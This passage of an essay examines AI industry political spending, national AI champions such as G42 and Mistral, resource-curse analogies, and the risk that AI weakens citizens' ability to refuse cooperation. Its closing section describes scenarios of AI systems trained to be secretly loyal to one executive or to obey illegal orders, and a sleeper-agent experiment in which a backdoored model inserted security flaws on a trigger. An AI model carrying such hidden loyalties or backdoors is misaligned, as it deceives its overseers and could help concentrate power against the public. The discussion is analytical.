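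The side that favours regulation had at least as much money as its opponents. Curi puts its spending on candidates at $48 million by mid-October, including gifts from AI researchers and other individuals. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) puts direct spending by pro-AI groups at just over $29 million, with $18.5 million for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats. The two counts use different methods, and neither includes all nonprofit spending.

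The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Some of the other contests were much cheaper.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | About $15 million for Bores from Public First, and over $8.1 million against him from Leading the Future | Bores lost |
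| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican, from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a committee that supports data centres | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint, a Republican, from Leading the Future | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | $857,000 for Scott Singer, a Republican, from Public First, and $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, from Leading the Future | Moskowitz won |
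| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican, from Public First | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, got the result it wanted in New York, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used the AI money against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

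The committees had a much better record in the primaries. An article on the website of Representative Lieu's office reports that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still awaiting theirs. But well over 90% of sitting House members usually win renomination, so a committee can get a similar record by backing people who were going to win anyway. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

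Musk alone spent about six times as much as all the AI super PACs. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) uses Bloomberg's count, which is lower than the $515 million that Porter takes from CNBC. Either sum is about 0.05% of the roughly $1 trillion Musk was worth by the autumn. For a household with $200,000, the same share would be $100.

According to *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026), more than $200 million of this went to races in Texas, where James Talarico campaigned against billionaire influence and became the first Democrat to win a Senate seat there since 1988. Of the 106 candidates Musk backed, 44 lost. Musk later said he felt "pretty foolish", though he wondered whether the results would have been even worse without his money.

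### Do donations buy policy?

Republicans lost all over the country in 2026, so the midterm results are weak evidence of what AI money did. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election were strong supporters of AI. But Republicans in Congress are friendlier to data centres than Democrats are, and the article gives no figure for strong supporters among the Republicans who kept their seats. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside certain local contests, although the new Congress is more likely to regulate it.

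Older research also suggests that campaign money has a modest effect on voters. In a 1994 study, the economist Steven Levitt compared House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, which controls for most differences in candidate quality. He found that an extra $100,000 of spending changed the result by less than a third of a percentage point.

Donors might still influence the winners. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three out of four cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to reduce support for what the donors wanted. Donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes money look more powerful than it is.

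But money may matter more at the start of the long process that leads to a vote. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local supporters who had all donated to campaigns. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the supporters were donors. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when their office had been told.

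In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared surveys on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what the government did. It adopted about 45% of the changes that four in five affluent Americans supported, but only 18% of those that one in five supported. Once they took the views of the affluent and of interest groups into account, the views of average citizens made almost no difference. This famous finding is weaker than it sounds, because other political scientists found in the same data that the middle class and the affluent disagreed on only 185 of the proposals, and that the affluent won 53% of those disputes. "Affluent" here also means people around the top tenth of incomes, so the study provides little evidence about billionaires.

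None of these studies measures legislators' fear very well. A super PAC that spends $8 million against one legislator may hope that a hundred others will notice and stay quiet about AI. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gives to candidates open to regulation, told Curi that he started donating because he did not want politicians to feel they "can't say anything". He had watched the crypto industry do this in 2024, when its main super PAC and allied committees spent up to $200 million. In July 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value.

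This strategy is harder to apply to AI. Few voters have views on stablecoins, but seven in ten oppose an AI data centre in their own community. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist who has studied disputes over corporate control in several countries, argues that business does best when the public isn't paying attention. His argument fits Mark Smith's finding that the US Chamber of Commerce tended to lose without public opinion on its side. It may also explain why the AI committees often choose bland names and run ads that don't mention AI, as The Texas Tribune (2026) described in the Texas primaries.

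Money can also go directly towards the president. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* listed $42 million from AI industry sources under Trump's name by July 2026, although he was not on the ballot. In December 2025, before the AI committees had spent much on the midterms, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Sacks had promoted the order, which gave the industry much of what Leading the Future was asking for. It is hard to know whether the donations influenced the order, since Trump had favoured light regulation from the start of his term. A sympathetic adviser such as Sacks may have been worth more to an AI company than several sympathetic members of Congress.

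### Rival donors

The two camps partly offset each other. A legislator whom Leading the Future threatens can now hope for help from Public First, much as Friedman's dissenter could try a second rich backer. In Florida both camps supported the same candidate for governor, the Republican Byron Donalds, and neither could be sure he would support the AI policy it wanted. Leading the Future funded a committee that backed him, while Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First ran ads praising his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws.

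Fortune (2026) concluded after the New York primary that AI companies were getting "very little in return". But donors can cancel each other out only on questions that divide them. OpenAI's president and Anthropic both want frontier AI companies to keep building more powerful models, and neither is likely to fund a candidate who would stop them. Anthropic may also gain from rules that big companies can afford to follow more easily than start-ups. Opponents of both would need other money, such as the $11.7 million that Guardrails Alliance, a group with support from technology workers, has raised.

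### When the economy depends on AI

A government may protect an industry without receiving any donations from it, as Lindblom argued about business in general. Amodei makes a similar argument about AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Data centres already account for a substantial part of American economic growth. The technology companies need the spending to continue so that their investments pay off, and the government needs the growth. Amodei thinks this gives both sides bad incentives, and he points to technology companies' reluctance to criticise the government and the government's extreme hostility to regulating AI.

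Jason Furman, who was Barack Obama's chief economic adviser, has estimated that investment in computers and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4% of the economy. This probably overstates how much growth depended on that investment, because much of the equipment was imported and, without the boom, interest rates might have been lower and other industries might have invested more. The stock market also depends on technology companies. In late 2025, seven of them made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A rule that cut their value by 10% would lower the index by more than 3%, and would reduce the value of millions of people's pensions.

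Amodei's larger fear is that AI will make most people's work unnecessary, and that they will lose their bargaining power as a result. He thinks democracy rests partly on the economy being unable to run without the population. If it could, a few very rich people might control policy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American output, which would be $600 billion today, and Musk's fortune had already passed that when Amodei wrote. Amodei wants higher taxes on the rich and more philanthropy, and says that companies should "simply choose not to be part of it".

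Amodei runs one of the companies he describes, and Anthropic's computing contracts are a large part of the boom he worries about. He also wrote that Anthropic tries to influence policy without taking sides in politics, a distinction that became harder to maintain once the company was funding one of the two camps. He has an interest in presenting Anthropic as the responsible exception, but his argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being one. The argument also goes against his financial interest insofar as it supports taxing people like him.

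His two pieces of evidence are about different kinds of dependence. Light regulation may mean the government is afraid to hurt the companies. The companies' silence suggests they are afraid of the government, and Anthropic learned within weeks of the essay that this fear was justified.

Bremmer expects the state and technology companies to combine into a "hybrid Leviathan", in which public institutions serve the commercial and political aims of a small technology elite. He says men such as Musk, Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel once hoped technology would let them escape the state. In his view, they changed their minds because advanced AI cannot grow without state support and because controlling the state had become more rewarding. He thinks this hybrid could be more dangerous than China's system, with fewer checks on abuse.

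### Who won when Musk and Trump fell out?

Bremmer published this account in the spring of 2025, while Musk was still working for Trump. Musk left at the end of May. Within days he called Trump's main tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination", and on 5 June Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Tesla lost about $150 billion in market value that day. Musk said SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat that evening.

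A week later Musk said he regretted some of his posts. He announced a new political party in July but soon dropped the idea. By September 2026 he was standing beside Trump at the White House, and he had given more than $276 million since July to help Republicans keep Congress, according to MPR News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026).

Neither Musk nor the government clearly won their quarrel. It was very expensive for Musk and he ended it quickly, though he may have returned to the Republicans simply because he disliked the Democrats more. Unlike the owner of Yukos, he criticised the president and kept his property and his freedom. The government could not carry out its threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that officials had reviewed them and found most too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel.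 Each side needed the other, so SpaceX and the government had largely merged even while Musk and the president were insulting each other.

Musk's position also depends on who is in power. Democrats have promised to investigate his businesses and his ties to Trump when they take control of Congress in January 2027. His half a billion dollars could not prevent this, so voters can still remove the politicians a rich man supports, although the government will need Musk's rockets whoever is elected.

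Brazil could confront Musk more easily than the United States could, because it depended less on his companies. In 2024 he defied orders from Brazil's Supreme Court to block certain accounts on X. The court shut X down across the country for about 40 days, until the company paid its fines and complied. Musk was already the richest man in the world, but Brazilians could post their opinions on another social network. NASA lacked a similar alternative in June 2025, when no other American spacecraft was ready to take over the regular flights of SpaceX's Dragon.

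## Do national AI champions make a country independent?

Brazilians had alternatives to X, but few countries have a home-grown alternative to the leading American AI models. Many governments are therefore spending heavily on AI sovereignty, the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies (Clancy and Naugle, *AI Sovereignty*, 2026). Some back a national champion, a company the government favours so that the country has a strong firm of its own. A champion may reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers, but backing one usually draws the government and the company closer together. A ministry that has spent years building up one AI company will have few other suppliers at home, and the company may have no other customer as large.

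### The fear of being cut off

Other governments experienced this dependence when the United States imposed an export ban in June 2026. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's most advanced models without warning, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

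Europe has reacted to this kind of risk before. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Its European allies spent billions on their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, which works well. But a navigation signal does much the same job for decades, while a country that matched the best AI model of 2026 would have to match a better one in 2027. The hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

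The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70% of the sovereign AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one. Clancy and Naugle compare AI with air power, where a country that buys fighter jets but cannot build them always relies on a foreign supplier.

A country without a national champion can protect itself from a sudden cut-off by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and essential services. The country would still depend on foreign developers for the next model, which is the main argument for building up a domestic company that can develop models.

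### One chairman in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in combining the state and its AI champion. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the national security adviser, chairs the AI company G42, and Fortune (2024) named him as its controlling shareholder. Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala also own stakes. The Abu Dhabi Media Office lists Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Mubadala's head, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, among the directors at G42's last board meeting of 2025. G42 supplies AI for government services, health care and finance.

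Al-Ittihad's *بحضور خالد بن محمد بن زايد.. طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 Sheikh Tahnoon chaired a meeting of Abu Dhabi's AI and Advanced Technology Council, which oversees AI policy. Thirteen days later he chaired the board of MGX, a technology investment fund that G42 and Mubadala helped to found, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026). Tahnoon is both the national security adviser and the chairman of G42, so the company can hardly refuse a request from him in his government role. This arrangement probably makes decisions faster, and it avoids public quarrels like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It also leaves an employee or customer in a dispute with G42 much like Weber's Prussian miners, with no separate authority to turn to.

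MGX protects the Emirates in a different way, by owning shares in American companies the country might come to depend on. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares in November 2026. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and Musk's xAI. If these companies take business from Emirati firms, the Emirates will still get some of the profits. But the shares do not guarantee access to the companies' models. MGX already owned part of Anthropic when the export ban led the company to withdraw its best models everywhere.

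The investments may also give the Emirates some influence over the companies. In a message to staff that Wired published in 2025, Dario Amodei worried that the prospect of further investment would give Gulf states soft power over Anthropic that would be hard to resist later. MGX has since invested in several of Anthropic's funding rounds.

The United States has far more influence over G42, because it controls the supply of advanced chips. G42 made its first big concession in 2023, when it agreed to phase out hardware from China's Huawei (Fortune, 2023). The next year Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and gained the right to audit how it used Microsoft's technology. In February 2026 an American official told Congress that G42 would build a system to let Washington check who was using G42's data centres, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.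 The State Department has tied future chips to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

In return, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips or their equivalent, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The first ones had arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. A July rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), goes further. It lets two Emirati AI companies buy chips without a licence, but they must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval again. TNW reports that G42's own permission expires around then, and that its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority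 of the company to American owners but had made no final decision.

Politics in Washington also affects the supply of chips. Entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company of the Trump family, shortly before Trump returned to office. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee count at least ten later policy actions that benefited the Emirates, and suggest this could be a "pay to play" scheme. The official who described G42's monitoring system rejected that suggestion, saying the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. Nobody has established that the purchase affected the approvals, but the next president could easily see the arrangement differently.

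If G42 did become an American company, the Emirates would keep the data centres on its territory and the skills of the people who run them, but most of the company would belong to owners whom Washington can regulate directly.

### Mistral and the French state

France's champion, Mistral, looks much more like an ordinary company. Three researchers founded it in 2023, and one of them, Arthur Mensch, runs it. Its largest outside shareholder is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral in September 2025. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, has a small stake.

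The French state is a customer of Mistral as well as an investor in it. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that makes Mistral's models available to all the armed services and several related public bodies, including the atomic energy commission. The ministry runs the models on French infrastructure, so it would not lose them immediately if it fell out with Mistral. Mistral also has commercial customers, such as the bank BNP Paribas and the shipping company CMA CGM, so it could probably survive turning down a military project. But a quarrel with the government would put other public orders at risk and might worry Mistral's investors.

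Mistral has influenced the government too. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, became an adviser to the company and owned shares in it. In late 2023, during the final talks on the EU's AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models. Mistral had lobbied against those rules. Supporters of France's position argued that heavy rules would crush the few European companies challenging the American ones. A few months after the talks, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some of the politicians who had accepted this argument felt misled. France may well have taken the same position without Mistral, but a government that wants its champion to succeed has a reason to regulate it lightly.

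Mistral also needs partners outside France. It is working with Bpifrance and MGX on a French data centre project of up to 3 gigawatts, where it will have priority access. So the company that is supposed to make France independent will share a project with a fund chaired by another country's national security adviser, and will probably fill it with American chips. Mistral's annualised revenue was more than $400 million in early 2026. By the third quarter, Anthropic was taking in that much every two or three days, so Mistral can't expect to match Anthropic's spending on computing without outside money.

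### South Korea's knockout contest

South Korea has several large technology companies, and its government made them compete, partly for political reasons. GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicts the South Korean government's position. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) reports that this answer spurred efforts to build Korean models.

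In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams from 15 applicants to build national models, and gave them access to chips and data. The teams had to train their models from scratch and aim for 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models, and they faced elimination about every six months. In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams. One of them, the internet company Naver, had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen models to process images, and the ministry judged this incompatible with an independent model.

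Naver replied that it had built the core of the model itself and that using an outside component was normal practice. Alibaba could not cut off Naver's access to the component, because Naver had already downloaded the weights. But a company that always borrows such components may never learn to build better ones.

The ministry then offered a place to a new team. Naver and its rival Kakao chose not to apply, and in February the place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up. Naver and Kakao could stay out because millions of Koreans use their search and messaging services every day. The other contestants included LG and SK Telecom, which also have large businesses outside AI. A start-up such as Motif or Upstage would find it harder to do without the government's chips.

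The contest has not kept the state and the companies separate. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, used to run LG's AI research, and LG's team got the highest marks in January. That does not make the judging unfair. LG's model did well on standard tests, and Naver lost its place although its former AI chief had become the president's adviser on AI. In a small field, most people who understand the entries well enough to judge them have probably worked for an entrant.

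Public money also reaches the industry through the National Growth Fund, which plans to put 150 trillion won (roughly $100 billion) into AI, chips and other advanced industries over five years. Half is to come from state-backed bonds and half from private investors. In March 2026 the fund helped lead a $400 million investment in Rebellions, which designs AI chips. If the fund also invests in the winning teams, the government will partly own teams that it also judges and buys from.

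| | G42 and MGX | Mistral | The Korean teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main owners | Sheikh Tahnoon and Abu Dhabi funds, with American minority investors in G42 | Founders and private investors, with a small public stake | Large business groups and start-up investors |
| Who is in charge | The national security adviser | A founder | Business families, managers and founders |
| Important customers | Government and large Emirati organisations for G42; MGX mainly invests | Businesses, ministries and the armed forces | Consumers and businesses, with the state as a hoped-for customer |
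| Could it refuse its government? | Hardly | Probably, at some cost | The large groups could; the start-ups less easily |
| What it needs from abroad | American chips and export approval | Chips and money for data centres | American chips |

South Korea's strongest protection against a cut-off may come from its memory chips rather than the contest. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia builds into its AI chips. Nvidia's customers would suffer quickly if that supply stopped, so the United States has a good reason not to treat South Korea too harshly. ASML gives the Netherlands a similar advantage, which its EU partners partly share.

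### What happens to the other firms?

Economists have studied industrial policy mostly in manufacturing, so their findings are only a rough guide to AI. A 2019 study of British investment grants by Chiara Criscuolo and three colleagues found that they created jobs in small firms but had no detectable effect in large ones. It also found no gain in productivity. Large companies seem to have taken the money for things they would have done anyway, which is some evidence against a policy of backing the biggest firm.

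How a government distributes its help also matters. In a 2015 study of Chinese manufacturers, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that subsidies and tax breaks raised productivity more in competitive industries, and when the government spread them across many firms. This favours the Korean approach over the Emirati one, at least until the contest has narrowed to its last winners.

A national champion can grow without making the country richer. Suppose two AI firms each sell $50 million a year to public bodies, and the government tells those bodies to prefer one of the firms. The champion's sales rise to $70 million and its rival's fall to $30 million. The champion has grown by 40%, but total sales are still $100 million, and the rival has less to spend on research.

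In 2006, India's government made more firms eligible for small-business support. Martin Rotemberg found that the newly eligible firms grew almost entirely at their competitors' expense when their products were rarely traded internationally, but that competitors lost little when the products were widely traded. A champion that sells mainly to its own government is therefore more likely to harm its domestic rivals than one that wins customers abroad.

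South Korea's heavy-industry drive of the 1970s had a similar flaw. Nathan Lane found that the industries Park Chung-hee targeted did expand. But Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin studied individual plants and found that labour and capital within those industries increasingly went to the wrong plants. Individual plants became more productive, but the overall productivity of the favoured industries did not rise relative to that of other industries.

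France has also tried to build a computing champion before. In the 1960s the United States blocked the sale of powerful computers for the French nuclear weapons programme, and in 1966 Charles de Gaulle's government responded with a plan for a national computer industry. The resulting company relied heavily on public orders and later became part of Bull. The state nationalised Bull in 1982 and spent billions of francs covering its losses in the early 1990s. But France kept the ability to build supercomputers, and in 2025 the state agreed to buy back the supercomputer business.

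Airbus is the best European example in favor of national champions. Governments supported it for decades while it lost money, and it eventually caught up with Boeing. Like Park's exporters, it had to satisfy foreign customers, in its case airlines that could buy American planes instead. But its aircraft still contain many American parts, so even this success did not end Europe's dependence on the United States.

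### Owning the oil

Yew and colleagues compare sovereign AI with the Middle East's long struggle to control its oil. In the early 20th century, foreign companies obtained exclusive rights to the oil in large areas in return for royalties. Later contracts gave governments more formal control, but officials who could not examine the companies' operations had little more than "token authority" over them.

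Many of these countries took ownership of their oil industries in the 1970s but still depended on foreign expertise. Their workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. British oil companies ran training programmes to make workers more productive rather than to produce experts who could replace the British.

Nvidia promotes sovereign AI to governments around the world and has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. Its NeMo tools for building models are free to download, but using them in a working service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. For a national data centre with 10,000 chips, that would be $45 million a year at the list price. The country would own the data centre, but its engineers would be trained in Nvidia's methods.

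Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much of the technology a country absorbs. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, already scores its suppliers on how much they train Saudis and do research in Saudi Arabia. A government buying AI could similarly check whether its own engineers can retrain a model or move it to another company's chips.

They admit the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came for a resource the country already had, whereas AI companies offer to bring the resource with them. This probably leaves a country that wants AI in a weaker position. Saudi Arabia completed its purchase of Aramco in 1980 and went on employing Americans while Saudi engineers gradually took over their jobs. Its oilfields kept earning money during the decades this took. An AI model can be out of date within a year, so a country that learns slowly will only learn to make outdated models.

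Nationalisation brought large benefits, since oil revenue that had gone to foreign shareholders went to the state. But a state that fully owned its oil still needed customers. When Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, a British-led boycott stopped nearly all its exports.

### What Huawei could not prove

A champion also has to persuade foreigners to trust it. Huawei says its employees own it, and it sold telephone network equipment worldwide. Governments feared that China's intelligence law could require it to spy on those networks or shut them down. Australia barred it from 5G mobile networks in 2018, and the United States pressed its other allies to do the same.

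The public evidence of spying was much weaker than the fear of it. Britain had a centre that inspected Huawei's equipment, and in 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious security defects in the equipment. Britain's cyber security agency blamed poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. In 2020 American officials said that Huawei could secretly enter networks through connections meant for police wiretaps. Huawei denied that it could, and the officials published no case in which it had.

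Britain still ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions had forced Huawei to change its chip suppliers, which made its future equipment harder to check. A clean record would have offered little assurance, because a company that maintains a network can change the software later. The Pentagon expressed the same worry about new versions of Claude.

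G42 has a similar problem because its chairman is in charge of the UAE's national security. In 2019 The New York Times reported that Emirati intelligence was using ToTok, a messaging app with links to G42, to spy on its users. ToTok denied it, but Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. A foreign hospital might reasonably hesitate to give G42 its patients' records.

Quartz suggests that a US government stake in OpenAI or Anthropic could create "the Huawei problem in reverse", with allies asking whether a company so close to Washington can act independently. They have some reason to ask, because from 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, and used it to read those countries' messages. The secret ownership became public only in 2020.

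A small, open shareholding in OpenAI by the American government would be nothing like Crypto AG, and American law already lets the government demand data that American companies store abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. The stake would give the government a financial motive as well as these legal powers, and would make it harder for OpenAI to win foreign customers. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms might reassure foreign customers that the company can resist its own government, but the government still cut them off three months later.

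## Does AI make a merger of state and firms harder to undo?

People have sometimes broken up a merger of state and firms by refusing to work. In 1980 the Polish state owned the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk and nearly every other large employer in the country. Hayek had warned that opponents of such a state could starve, but the state also needed them to build its ships and dig its coal. That August, strikes forced the government to accept Solidarity, a trade union independent of the Communist Party. The government later banned the union under martial law, but new strikes in 1988 helped push it to negotiate. In the partly free elections of 1989, Solidarity won almost every seat it could contest. The movement succeeded partly because Moscow did not send troops.

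Rulers have also needed officials and soldiers. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing German politician, seized Berlin with rebel troops. Senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up within five days. In East Germany the secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. When some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the commanders of the armed police let them pass, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later.

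Several writers argue that AI could remove this check. If AI can do the work of the shipbuilders, the civil servants and the soldiers, a government that has merged with its AI suppliers would not need most people's cooperation, so their refusal to work would do little to restrain it.

Such a merger might also have no natural end. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, observes that governments used to take control of factories mainly during major wars. Henry Ford's factories made bombers during the Second World War, then went back to making cars. AI is useful to soldiers and spies in peacetime too, so Carvalho can imagine the leading companies becoming a permanent part of the security state. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

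### Revenue without workers

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, that a government that taxes wages has a financial reason to build schools and keep people healthy, because educated, healthy people earn more and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work, the government would live on taxes from AI companies instead, and that reason would disappear.

*The Intelligence Curse* compares this to a rentier state, which gets most of its money from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' work. In Iraq, oil supplies 90% of the government's income, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. *The Intelligence Curse* puts the figure at 75% in Saudi Arabia and about 30% in Norway.

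The US federal government still gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. From October 2025 to April 2026 it collected $3,320 billion, of which 67% was income and payroll tax withheld at source, mostly from pay, and only 6% was corporate income tax. These figures come from the *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress. The share that comes from wages is a little lower than 67%, because some of the tax is withheld from pensions and some is later refunded.

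Suppose half of all wages became profit for AI companies. Americans earned roughly $7.8 trillion in wages over those seven months, so the companies would gain $3.9 trillion. Suppose also they paid the full 21% corporate tax on it, tax withheld from pay fell by half, and nothing else changed.

| Source of federal revenue over seven months | Actual | If half of wages became AI company profit |
|---|---|---|
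| Tax withheld from pay | $2,228 billion (67%) | $1,114 billion (37%) |
| Tax on the AI companies' new profit | None | $820 billion (27%) |
| Other corporate tax | $197 billion (6%) | $197 billion (7%) |
| Everything else | $895 billion (27%) | $895 billion (30%) |
| Total | $3,320 billion | $3,026 billion |

The government would then depend on AI companies about as much as Norway depends on oil. If five companies shared the new profit equally, each would pay $164 billion in tax, not far below what all American corporations together pay now. Ministers would be very reluctant to let one of them fail or move abroad. If the *whole* wage bill became AI profit, the companies would provide 60% of government revenue, still less than oil provides in Saudi Arabia.

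The real numbers could be worse for the government. Companies can deduct the cost of new data centres and move profits to countries with lower taxes, and people who had lost their wages would need more help. Congress could raise the tax rate, and a rate of about 29% would replace all the lost revenue. But the companies would have strong reasons and a lot of money to fight the increase.

The federal accounts show no sign of this shift yet. In the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year, revenue from income and payroll taxes grew while revenue from corporate income tax fell by 24%, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). One reason is a 2025 law that lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment immediately, so for now the AI building boom reduces corporate tax. Corporate tax also began declining long before the AI boom, falling from 3.5%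 of the economy in 1962 to an estimated 1.2% in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context*.

Official forecasters don't expect a shift either. The White House (2026) projected in April that corporate tax would raise 13% as much as individual income tax in 2036, down from 15% in 2026. This isn't strong evidence against Drago and Laine, because budget forecasts rarely allow for a change as large as the one they have in mind.

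### What oil did to democracy

The comparison with oil is only worrying if depending on oil income harms a country's politics. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe hundreds of books and articles about the idea that oil makes a country more likely to have an autocratic government, weak institutions, civil war and slow growth. In the best-known study, the political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil hinders democracy.

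A simple comparison of countries may mislead, because many oil states were autocracies before they found oil. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, some back to the 19th century, and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only from about 1980. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves. If Ross and Andersen are right, oil strengthened autocrats once the state and the oil companies had merged. But a lot else changed in those years, so the timing does not prove that the mergers were the cause.

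Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy beforehand did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials before it found oil, and it kept taxing its citizens' wages afterward. The United States would also enter an AI boom with old democratic institutions, which is a good reason to expect it to do better than Iraq.

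Even an autocracy that does not need its citizens for revenue sometimes shares its income with them. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income from 1995 to 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person a year, and had each kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. The comparable figure in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much each ruler had to fear a revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during an armed rebellion, which gave him good reason to spend money on clinics.

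Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would be a credible threat to a government with advanced AI, because it could spot rebels early and send drones after them. Their argument about money therefore depends partly on a separate argument about force.

### Orders that nobody can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument about force. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. An AI system doing their work might never refuse if its makers train it to obey one person.

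This can start without a plot. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which to obey when the two conflict. Years later a president gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

A company could also hide whom its systems serve. Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive whose AI systems do most of the company's research, and who tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model helps build its successor with the same loyalty, and eventually the company sells one of these models to the army. No human engineer has to take part, so there is nobody to raise the alarm.

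In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a fixed trigger is much simpler than a hidden loyalty, because a secretly loyal model would have to identify its master's interests in situations nobody had planned for and also pass the army's tests.

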